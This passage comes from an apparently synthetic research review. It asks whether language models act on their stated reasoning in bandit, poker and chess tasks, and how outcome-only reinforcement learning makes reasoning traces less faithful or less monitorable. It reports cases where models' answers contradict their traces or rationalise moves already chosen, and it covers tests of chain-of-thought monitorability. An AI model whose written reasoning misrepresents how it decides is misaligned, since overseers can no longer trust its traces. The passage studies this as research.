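Both models earned higher rewards after training. Before training, the 2B model tried about 40% of the buttons in ten-button games. After training, it tried roughly half, and an extra reward for pressing a new button raised this to 70%. Training also weakened the 2B model's habit of repeating whichever button appeared most often in its history, even when that button gave low rewards. With up to ten repetitions in the history, it did this 70% of the time before training and 35% after. The habit remained strong when the history contained many more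 repetitions.

The same method also helped in tic-tac-toe, where it raised the 2B model's average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they didn't test this directly. They measured the gap only in the 27B model, trained only the other two models, and don't report measuring the gap after training. Their results show that the trained models choose better buttons, but it is still unknown whether those choices follow more closely from the models' own calculations.

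As a simpler fix, the researchers made the 27B model press every button once at the start, and it then did almost as well as the UCB rule. It could evidently choose well among buttons it had tried, so its main weakness was in exploring rather than in acting on its reasoning in general.

### Information that the model has but does not use

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for knowledge inside the model instead of in its text. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game with hidden information:

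- In repeated two-player games, each player chooses A or B, and the model has to work out how often its opponent chooses each.
- In a simplified form of poker, each of three players holds one hidden card.
- In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word, but one of them doesn't know the word and tries to hide this.

To decode what a model had worked out, the researchers recorded its internal activity just before it chose an action. This activity is a long list of numbers, h. They then trained a simple predictor, called a linear probe, to turn it into probabilities for the hidden fact:

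p = softmax(Wh + b).

Training adjusts W and b until the output matches the true answers in thousands of games, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. The language model itself doesn't change. The researchers tested the probes on new games and compared the probes' outputs with the model's answers to direct questions.

In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers about the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a different decoding method. A model can therefore have more information than it states.

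They next asked how much a player could earn by acting on the decoded information. Suppose A pays 2 points if the opponent plays A and 8 if the opponent plays B, while B pays 6 and 3. If the probe gives a 70% chance that the opponent will play A, the expected payoffs are:

- for A, 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8
- for B, 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1

The best response is B. In the repeated two-action games, choosing the best response this way would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time.

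That figure makes the models look worse than they were. The comparison used the probabilities a model gave to both actions, so a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would still gain a little by choosing it every time. A more informative result is that Llama 3.1 70B got only 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play, which is still poor for a choice between two actions.

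### Why decoding does not prove use

The researchers trained each probe on the true answers, so it learned whatever pattern in the model's activity predicted them. The model may not use that pattern when it chooses an action. Sobotka and colleagues say so, and several of their results show why this matters.

As a control, they trained a similar predictor on the information in the prompt instead of the model's activity. It stayed near chance for the equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the model must have done some computation to represent those. But for the opponent's strategy, the control did almost as well as the probe. The 95% figure is based on this belief, which may be little more than a count of the opponent's past moves.

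The researchers also pushed the model's internal activity in the direction the probe had found, to see whether its choices would change. In the repeated games, the choices shifted as expected in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was close to chance for gpt-oss in poker and for the models in The Chameleon. Okcu and colleagues also found that editing the model's internal activity gave them only limited control over its action in their grid world.

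In another experiment, the opponent was one of two types, and the researchers varied how hard it was to tell which. Llama 3.1 70B chose the best response 94% of the time in the version where its belief about the type was hardest to decode. It probably chose well without identifying the type.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that their payoff comparison doesn't depend on how the model chose, since the available information would have supported better play. This is fair, but it shows only that the model missed an opportunity. All payoffs in these games were random, so in about half of them one of the player's two actions pays more whatever the opponent does. The model needs no belief about its opponent in such a game, and a mistake comes from misreading or ignoring the payoffs. The paper's example game is one of these.

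The models also had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how often a model reasons well in writing and then acts badly.

One cause of the poor play was label bias, which was unrelated to strategy. Llama 3.1 70B often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but much less when it was labeled B. The preference for A remained even when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise the models' payoffs.

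### Reasoning and betting in poker

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* graded written reasoning directly. GPT-4.1-mini served as the judge and scored 20 reasoning traces per model from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the model reasoned from game theory or from rules of thumb, whether its facts were right, and whether its action followed from its reasoning. These are the scores for Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game:

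| Model | Game-theoretic reasoning | Facts | Action follows reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 |

The study includes an example of each kind of error. GPT-4o called a king and a ten a weak hand and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that a three and a ten were weak and that it should fold, but then raised. The second case is a knowing-doing gap in the strictest sense, because the model's action contradicts its own conclusion.

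Such cases seem fairly rare. Every model except the specially trained one in the last row scored higher for acting on its reasoning than for either of the other two qualities. A score of 1.85 could mean that 15% of the traces were ambiguous or that about 7% plainly contradicted the action. The judge also graded itself and gave itself the highest score for facts.

The last row shows Qwen2.5-7B after the researchers trained it on about 5,000 examples of professional-style reasoning and then used reinforcement learning with a reward for each action. Its reasoning became more like a professional's than o4-mini's was, but its factual accuracy improved only slightly, and it still lost to CFR+, an algorithm that approximates equilibrium play. A reader judging by style would have seen expert reasoning followed by poor bets, but the problem was often a wrong number in the reasoning.

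The researchers then gave the model a solver. Their system, ToolPoker, begins its reasoning, sends the situation to the solver, and receives a recommended action along with figures such as the chance of winning. It then finishes its reasoning and acts. In Limit Texas Hold'em, it won 60 to 63 chips from each of three learning algorithms, while the trained model without a solver had lost 77 to 83 chips to each. ToolPoker lost 5 chips to a fourth opponent based on equilibrium play. Each match lasted only 100 hands, so small differences could easily be luck, but an improvement of about 140 chips against each of the three algorithms is less likely to be.

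ToolPoker also scored close to 2 on all three points. However, the solver supplied both the facts and the action, so the model no longer had to derive a good bet from its own analysis. The tool improves the model's poker and makes its explanations more accurate, but this doesn't show that the model became better at acting on its own reasoning.

### Telling the explanations apart

At least four processes can make a model appear to know the right action and take another. A change to the bandit task could help to distinguish them:

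| Possible cause | Change to the test | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails to carry out its stated choice | A program presses the button named in the conclusion | The mistakes disappear |
| A habit from training overrides the reasoning | Rename or reorder the buttons | The mistakes move with the familiar name or position |
| The model has lost track of the game | Supply correct counts and scores | The mistakes disappear |
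| The text does not govern the action | Change the scores in the trace | The choice stays the same |

Models sometimes fail to carry out a choice they have stated, as the poker model did when it decided to fold and then raised. But such failures account for few of the errors in Wang's study and probably not many in the other poker study. They would not explain Gemma2's printed answer either, because that model pressed the button it had named.

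The evidence for habits is stronger. Sobotka and colleagues shifted a model's preference by changing which action was called A, even though the game stayed the same. Schmied and colleagues found that models favoured familiar buttons and that the smallest model repeated frequent choices. They suspect the repetition comes from pretraining. Such a habit can also affect the reasoning itself, which may be why Gemma2 named green as the best button right after giving other buttons an infinite score.

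Errors in tracking the game explain many of the failures in video games and poker, but not most of the bandit results, where the model had usually identified the right button. Failures caused by tracking errors aren't strictly knowing-doing gaps, because the model lacked the relevant facts. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark of long business-style decision tasks, addresses this by comparing each model with a program that receives the same information and draws the best possible inferences from it. Without such a comparison, an evaluator may blame a model for not acting on something it could not have worked out.

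It is harder to tell whether the written reasoning determines the action. In the bandit games, models that wrote no reasoning tried only 25% of ten buttons, compared with 65% for the two larger models when they wrote it. Reinforcement learning also worked much better with written reasoning than without. So the text made a difference, though perhaps only through the extra computation. But a model trained to imitate the UCB rule's choices did about as well without the written calculations as with them, so good choices don't require such text. The most direct test would be to alter the scores in a trace and see whether the model pressed a different button, which Schmied and colleagues did not do.

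### What newer models show

Models that reason at length before acting have a smaller gap between judgement and action on some tests. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) checked whether models recognised that a task required an outside tool and whether they then used one. It took the share of cases in which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for the version that reasons first. The two kinds of mismatch offset each other in this measure, so a small difference does not necessarily mean that mismatches were rare.

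Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could not look inside these models, so they relied on the beliefs the models stated. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, mostly lost the preference for a particular letter. Claude wrote down its beliefs about the opponent before choosing.

GPT-5.4 mini answered without such reasoning. In the two-action games, only 8.5% of its choices earned less than it could have earned by acting on its own stated beliefs. That share rose to 28.1% when the researchers added a third action.

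## Good moves with poor reasoning after training on results

The opposite mismatch, a good move with a poor explanation, often appears after outcome-only reinforcement learning, which scores the final move and ignores the text before it. In two chess studies from 2026, this training made language models much better at choosing moves, but their reasoning traces got worse by at least one measure. The studies' results seem to conflict on whether the traces also became less accurate.

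### How the reward acts on the text

Both studies used versions of a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each position, the model writes several answers, and a program gives each one a reward and compares it with the rest of the group. If answer i gets the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes every token in the answer more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely.

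Suppose a model writes eight answers to the Re8 position. Three explain the mate correctly and play Re8, three play Re8 because it "pins the knight", and two play Re7. If Re8 gets a reward of 1 and any other move gets 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives all six Re8 answers an advantage of 0.58 and the two Re7 answers an advantage of −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the false claim about the pin as strongly as the correct explanation.

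The training therefore changes the text, but it makes any phrase that tends to appear alongside good moves more common, even if the phrase is false. In tactical puzzles, the best move is often a check that leads to mate. This may be why Kim, Wang and colleagues found that their outcome-trained models tended to choose a check and then claim a forced mate in 10 that did not exist.

Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which can help preserve its writing style. Dionisopoulos and colleagues used no such penalty, and Kim, Wang and colleagues gave theirs a weight of only 0.001.

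Kim, Wang and colleagues also found that training on outcomes alone can produce very different reasoning text with similar accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B this way with different limits on the length of its answers. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model often wrote long traces that went through the legal moves without analysing them. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it settled on traces of about 200 tokens and reached similar accuracy. Under the 2,048-token limit, traces of 256 to 512 tokens led to the right move 86% of the time, compared with 27% for traces above 1,024 tokens. The researchers interpret the long traces as a sign of confusion, though hard positions could also cause both the length and the mistakes.

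### Training on best moves and on best lines

Dionisopoulos and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave a legal move in only 8% of positions. They compared two main kinds of training data. *Best-move* examples show a board followed by the engine's chosen move, with no reasoning. *Best-line* examples continue with four to six half-moves of best play by both sides and end with the change in the engine's evaluation.

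The researchers fine-tuned one model on about 60 million tokens of mostly best-move data and another on the same amount of mostly best-line data. The rest of each mixture included material such as explanations written by larger models. They trained a third model on the first mixture and then on the second. They then used reinforcement learning on about 16,000 questions of four kinds: play a move, pick the best of five moves, pick the worst of five, and list a piece's legal moves. The reward depended only on the answers.

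The table gives results on 400 positions before and after reinforcement learning. Move rank runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best.

| Fine-tuning data | Legal moves | Move rank | Moves mentioned in the trace that are legal | Reasoning quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 55% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 | 48% → 83% | 5.0 → 2.2 |
| Best lines | 52% → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 48% → 88% | 4.9 → 5.1 |
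| Best moves, then best lines | 54% → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 | 47% → 90% | 5.1 → 4.8 |

Because the move rank leaves out illegal moves, the average after training includes many positions in which the model had previously failed to find any legal move. Those positions were probably harder than the rest, so the ranks may understate the improvement in play.

The quality score averages the model judge's ratings for efficacy, efficiency and agreement, and excludes factual accuracy. An average can hide a fall in one rating, but 2.2 is too low for any of the three to have stayed high, because even if two had dropped to the minimum of 1, the third could be at most 4.6. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also looked at the agreement rating separately and found that the best-move model's answers stopped fitting its reasoning, while the best-line models' answers mostly still fit theirs.

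The finished best-move model wrote the trace about king and rook moves that came before the answer b2b3. It then opened a second reasoning section, left it empty, and gave the answer.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that such a model plays chess well but is poor at putting its reasoning into words, so it may be rationalising a move it has "already decided". The training data make this plausible. Best-move examples teach a model to choose a move without writing anything first, and reinforcement learning can then improve that skill without using the model's written reasoning. Writing out a best line, meaning a sequence of best moves, is much closer to reasoning in text because each move depends on the ones before it.

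The best-move model also seems to have become better at identifying facts about the board while its prose got worse. Its score on factual questions, such as whether one piece can capture another, rose from 39.5% to 71.1% during reinforcement learning, which did not include such questions. Some of this gain may come from the model following the answer format more reliably.

The researchers' nine smaller experiments weaken the case for best lines. Each used 15 million tokens of fine-tuning data and about 8,000 questions for reinforcement learning, and reasoning quality fell in all nine. It fell from 4.2 to 2.4 with best lines alone and from 4.7 to 3.1 with best lines plus other data. The corresponding best-move runs ended at 2.1 and 2.4. Best lines may protect the reasoning only when there are enough of them, but that conclusion depends on two large runs with a single base model.

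The smaller runs also show that reasoning can get worse even when play does not improve. The move rank rose in only four of the nine runs, and in the other five both scores fell. In the run with best lines alone, the rank barely changed, and by the end 64% of the model's moves were trivial, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or moving a rook back and forth. Such moves are usually legal, so they are an easy way to earn some reward.

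### When models stop stating their evaluations

Kim, Wang and colleagues first taught their models the fixed trace format with 10,000 synthetic examples, each analysing three candidate moves. Outcome-only training then rewarded the final move according to the player's chance of winning after it, as estimated by a small chess network. A second version of the training also rewarded correct claims in the trace.

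| Model | Training after fine-tuning | Reference move found | Win-rate error (points) | Overlap with the engine's line | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21.2% | 31.0 | 32.3% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome only | 53.4% | 45.2 | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 | 37.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 21.5% | 34.6 | 34.1% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome only | 54.1% | 73.2 | 33.0% | 31.2% |
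| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 | 36.2% | 98.5% |

Consistency is the share of positions in which the model chooses the candidate move it gave the highest win rate. Kim, Wang and colleagues conclude that nearly 70% of the outcome-trained Llama model's choices contradict its own analysis. This conclusion is probably too strong, because they also say that outcome-trained models often gave nearly identical win rates or none at all. A trace without win rates cannot pass the consistency test, though it doesn't contradict the chosen move.

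After outcome-only training, Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models, had a win-rate error of 100 points and a consistency of 0%. Each missing estimate counts as 100 points, so the model had almost certainly stopped giving win rates. It still found the reference move in 54.6% of positions, more often than any other model in the study. Qwen3-1.7B ended up in almost the same state, with an error of 99.9 points.

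Omissions could explain much of the decline in the larger models too. If Qwen3-8B left out about 21% of its estimates and the rest were as accurate as before, its error would rise from 31.0 to 45.2 points. The Llama model would have to leave out about 59% to account for its own increase. These shares are close to the falls in consistency, which were 24 and 67 percentage points. The remaining estimates may also have become less accurate, but the averages don't show how much each cause contributed.

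More training would probably have made Qwen3-8B look worse. Kim, Wang and colleagues write that its error exceeded 90 points by step 200 of 300, so the 45.2 in the table presumably comes from an earlier checkpoint.

Outcome-only training also reduced the number of different candidate moves in Qwen3-8B's traces, from 2.2 to 1.6 per trace. The model's accuracy in identifying captures fell from 39.9% to 21.5%, but its accuracy on checks rose from 65.1% to 93.6%. The Llama model became less accurate on both captures and checks.

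### Rewarding claims that a program can check

The second version of the training is called verifiable process supervision. Its total reward is

R = R_form + R_acc + λ · Σₖ wₖrₖ.

R_form rewards the correct format and R_acc rewards the move. Each rₖ is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. Kim, Wang and colleagues set λ to 1, so a perfect set of claims could earn as much reward as a certain win. A missing claim earns nothing, so the model can't raise its score by leaving out difficult ones.

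There are seven kinds of claim: win rate, advantage in pawns, continuation, capture, check, forced mate, and whether the chosen move has the highest stated win rate. For a numerical claim that differs from the engine's value by d,

r = 1 − (d − δ) / (Δ − δ),

with full credit if d is at most δ and none if it is above Δ. For win rates, δ is 0.1 points and Δ is 10. For the advantage in pawns, they are 0.1 and 3.

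Suppose a model analyses a move that captures a pawn, and the engine gives the player a 60% chance of winning after it. There is no forced mate, so six kinds of claim apply. The model claims the following:

| Claim | Model | Engine or rules | Score | Equal weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 65% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.167 | 0.205 |
| Advantage in pawns | +1.68 | +1.10 | 0.83 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
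| Continuation | First two of four moves match | Four moves | 0.70 | 0.167 | 0.251 |
| Capture | None | Captures a pawn | 0 | 0.167 | 0.145 |
| Check | None | None | 1 | 0.167 | 0.102 |
| Highest win rate chosen | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.167 | 0.102 |

With equal weights, the claims earn 0.67. If the move earns 0.60, the total is 1.27, excluding the format reward. Naming the capture correctly would raise the total to 1.44. Under outcome-only training, both versions of the trace would earn 0.60.

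The adaptive weights direct more of the reward to claims that the model still gets wrong. The program keeps a running average μₖ of the model's score on each kind of claim and sets

wₖ proportional to exp((1 − μₖ) / T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favor weak areas, and a minimum weight of 0.05 keeps every claim counted. The table uses T = 1 and assumed running averages of 0.25 for win rates, 0.30 for pawns, 0.05 for continuations, 0.60 for captures and 0.95 for the last two claims. The same trace then earns 0.65 for its claims. Correct checks earn less than before, and a better continuation would earn more.

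In the plotted run, the model mastered checks within 50 steps, and their weight fell to the minimum. Continuations remained the hardest claim and ended with a weight of 0.24. The adaptive scheme made only a modest difference after fine-tuning on 10,000 positions. After fine-tuning on a million, it reduced the win-rate error from 22.0 to 18.7 points compared with fixed weights.

Rewarding claims did not make either 8B model play worse. Qwen3-8B's estimated rating was 1706, compared with 1670 after outcome-only training, and the Llama model's was 1744, compared with 1670. A training step for Qwen3-8B took about 630 seconds instead of 610. The extra checking added little time because the researchers had run Stockfish on the positions in advance.

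Model judges also gave the traces higher scores. Among Qwen models of nearly equal accuracy, the average score was 3.42 out of 5 when training rewarded claims and 2.58 when it rewarded only outcomes. However, the outcome-only model had never learned the fixed format, so this difference combines the effects of the format and the reward. The table above is better evidence of the reward's effect because all the models in it started from the same kind of fine-tuning.

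The same approach worked for school mathematics. Kim, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a collection of word problems, and checked the model's arithmetic steps and whether its final answer matched the conclusion of its reasoning trace.

| Training after fine-tuning | Correct answers | Correct arithmetic steps | Answer matches trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
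| Outcome only | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Outcome and claims | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Outcome-only training again produced many answers that did not match the reasoning. The arithmetic improved slightly in this test, although according to the paper's abstract such training degrades it. The arithmetic did get worse in a second test with the base version of the model, where correct steps fell from 66.9% to 61.8%. When only the steps were rewarded, the answer matched the trace 81.7% of the time, so correct steps were not enough to make the answer consistently match the conclusion of the reasoning.

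### Why the studies seem to disagree

In every run by Dionisopoulos and colleagues, reinforcement learning increased the share of moves mentioned in the reasoning trace that were legal. But Kim, Wang and colleagues found larger errors in the win rates their models claimed. Both results can be correct, partly because the two studies' rewards favored different knowledge.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues didn't list the legal moves when they asked their models to play, so to earn any reward the models had to learn which moves were legal. One of the other three kinds of question tested knowledge of legal moves directly. Kim, Wang and colleagues included the legal moves in the prompt, and their models could earn the full outcome reward without estimating a win rate.

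The two measures also treat omissions in opposite ways. Suppose a trace mentions five moves, three of them legal, and gives three win rates that are each 20 points off. After training, it mentions one legal move and gives no win rates. The share of legal moves rises from 60% to 100%, but the missing win rates raise the win-rate error from 20 points to 100. Readers would see an improvement in one study and a sharp decline in the other, from the same change in the text. Reporting the number of claims per trace alongside their accuracy would prevent these conflicting conclusions.

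Kshirsagar's chess experiment shows that a reward can have a narrow effect. After fine-tuning, the model falsely claimed checkmate in 28 of 100 test positions. Reinforcement learning then penalized false checkmate claims as much as illegal moves, and the model stopped making them, whether it reasoned entirely in words or partly in hidden vectors. Its accuracy at finding the engine's best move stayed flat. Kshirsagar describes the disappearance of false claims as a side effect of rewarding legality, but the training penalized these claims explicitly. Because the test positions contained no real checkmates, a model that never claimed checkmate would also have had a perfect score on this measure.

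Outcome-only training can also improve a trace. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small chess models whose traces consisted entirely of moves. After reinforcement learning on puzzles, the candidate moves and predicted replies in their traces were stronger. The traces also included the correct move more often, and the models were more likely to choose the best candidate in the trace.

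The format probably helped, since a trace made only of moves can't contain false remarks about pins. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the continuations written by Kim, Wang and colleagues' Qwen model also consisted of moves, and they got worse. The reward also differed. Shen and colleagues' models wrote one trace and then had to play every move of the solution correctly to get any reward, so predicting later moves could help them, whereas Kim, Wang and colleagues rewarded only a single move. Even so, Shen and colleagues' models learned to search more widely rather than further ahead, and on hard puzzles the training sometimes strengthened their preference for a wrong move.

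### Whether the answer still depends on the trace

A trace can get worse because the model no longer needs it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting traces short after every token and measuring how likely the model was to give its eventual answer. If pₖ is that probability after k of the trace's T tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

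(1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. The result is close to zero if the answer was already settled at the start. They also measured sufficiency, by removing the answer from the trace and checking whether another model reached the same conclusion with and without seeing the question.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with outcome rewards. Accuracy generally rose, but the causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points.

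The researchers then trained separate models to answer the same questions without any reasoning. On tasks where the original traces scored low on both measures, these models did about as well as the models trained with reasoning. On the other tasks, the models trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher. This is good evidence that models trained only on outcomes stop relying on their traces mainly when they can learn to solve the task without them. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect this happened with their best-move model.

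Some studies have found that traces become more informative early in outcome-only training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examined this with hints, much as Anthropic had done. A second model read each trace and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. Its score was the share of influenced answers it correctly identified multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified.

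| Training questions | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Most of the gains came early in training, and they depended on the training questions. The early figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of that period, which partly reflects luck. Xiong and colleagues linked the gains to less varied answers and more attention to the prompt, and found no sign that the models relied more on their written reasoning. A model can therefore become more open about hints without using that reasoning more.

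### Other ways to train the reasoning

A small number of good examples can change how a model uses its trace. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where the reasoning had become almost irrelevant, including small sudokus and problems from the board game Go. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved. The model may have been unable to write useful reasoning for these tasks until it had seen some.

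Yu and colleagues also added causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding either one generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model might earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, so they also removed paraphrases of the question before testing, and the gain remained.

The reward for causal importance has a similar weakness. A model could make its answer depend on having written something, without making it depend on what the text means. *Why2Speak* (2026) found this problem with a reward for relying on the reasoning. Altering a trace changed the model's behaviour mostly because it disrupted the expected format. A control with filler text showed that the reward had not made the model rely more on the content of its reasoning. A reward for causal importance should therefore compare the real trace with filler of the same length.

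Combining rewards for answers and reasoning can also fail. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) trained models that read both images and text, and rewarded them only when an answer was correct and the reasoning supported it. The models learned shortcuts and did not learn to distinguish valid from invalid reasoning. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), equal rewards for correctness and faithfulness largely cancelled each other out. Faithfulness improved slowly and correctness stagnated.

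Kim, Wang and colleagues may have avoided this conflict because the facts they rewarded, such as which moves are captures or checks, are useful for choosing a move. They also tried using GPT-4o-mini's ratings as the reward, but GPT-4o later gave the resulting traces an average of 2.25 out of 5, compared with 3.42 when the reward was based on program-checked claims. Using the ratings also added about 25% to the training time.

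### Faithful reasoning or better writing

Rewarding true and consistent claims produces better explanations, but a model could learn to write them after choosing a move. Kim, Wang and colleagues ran two tests relevant to this. In one, they replaced the move named in the trace's conclusion with another candidate. In the other, they changed which candidate had the highest win rate. They then counted how often the final move changed.

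| Training | Changed the named move | Changed the order of the win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 57.8% | 41.5% |
| Outcome and claims | 83.6% | 93.6% |

When training rewarded the models' claims, the final move depended much more on the written win rates. This is evidence that the text had gained influence, and the win-rate result is especially useful because it doesn't come just from changing the move's name. The comparison with outcome-only training is less clear, because those models often wrote no win rates or nearly equal ones, so there was little to alter.

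But the reward had directly trained the models to choose the move with the highest stated win rate. The test shows that they learned this rule, but not where the win rates came from. A model might recognise Re8 from similar positions, write 100% beside it and lower figures beside the other candidates, and then choose the highest number. Every claim in the trace could be true, and changing the numbers would change the move, even though the model didn't find Re8 by comparing win rates.

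An evaluator could first ask for a move without a reasoning trace, or with filler in place of one. If accuracy stays near 54%, the model doesn't need the content of its analysis to play this well. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) makes the related point that, in models that rate image quality, the reasoning may be enough to support a score even if the model doesn't need it to produce the score.

Correcting the trace, by replacing the model's win rates with the engine's, would be as informative as corrupting it. A model that chooses by these numbers should then almost always find the best move when it is among the candidates. If the model had already favored the right move and written the numbers to match, the correction would help much less. The evaluator could also check whether the model nearly always chooses the first candidate, which would suggest that it had chosen before making the comparison.

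The most important test is whether the facts in the trace affect the win rates. An evaluator can test this by making the two changes to the Re8 example described earlier and checking the win rate after each. If the evaluator inserts the false claim that the knight can capture on e8, a model that uses the claim should lower the win rate it writes next. If the knight really is on c7 and the model reports the capture but still gives Re8 a win rate of 100%, it has learned to write a true statement that it doesn't use in its evaluation.

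These tests need several training runs for each kind of reward. When *Why2Speak* repeated its accuracy-only training with three random seeds, the results varied more between seeds than between rewards.
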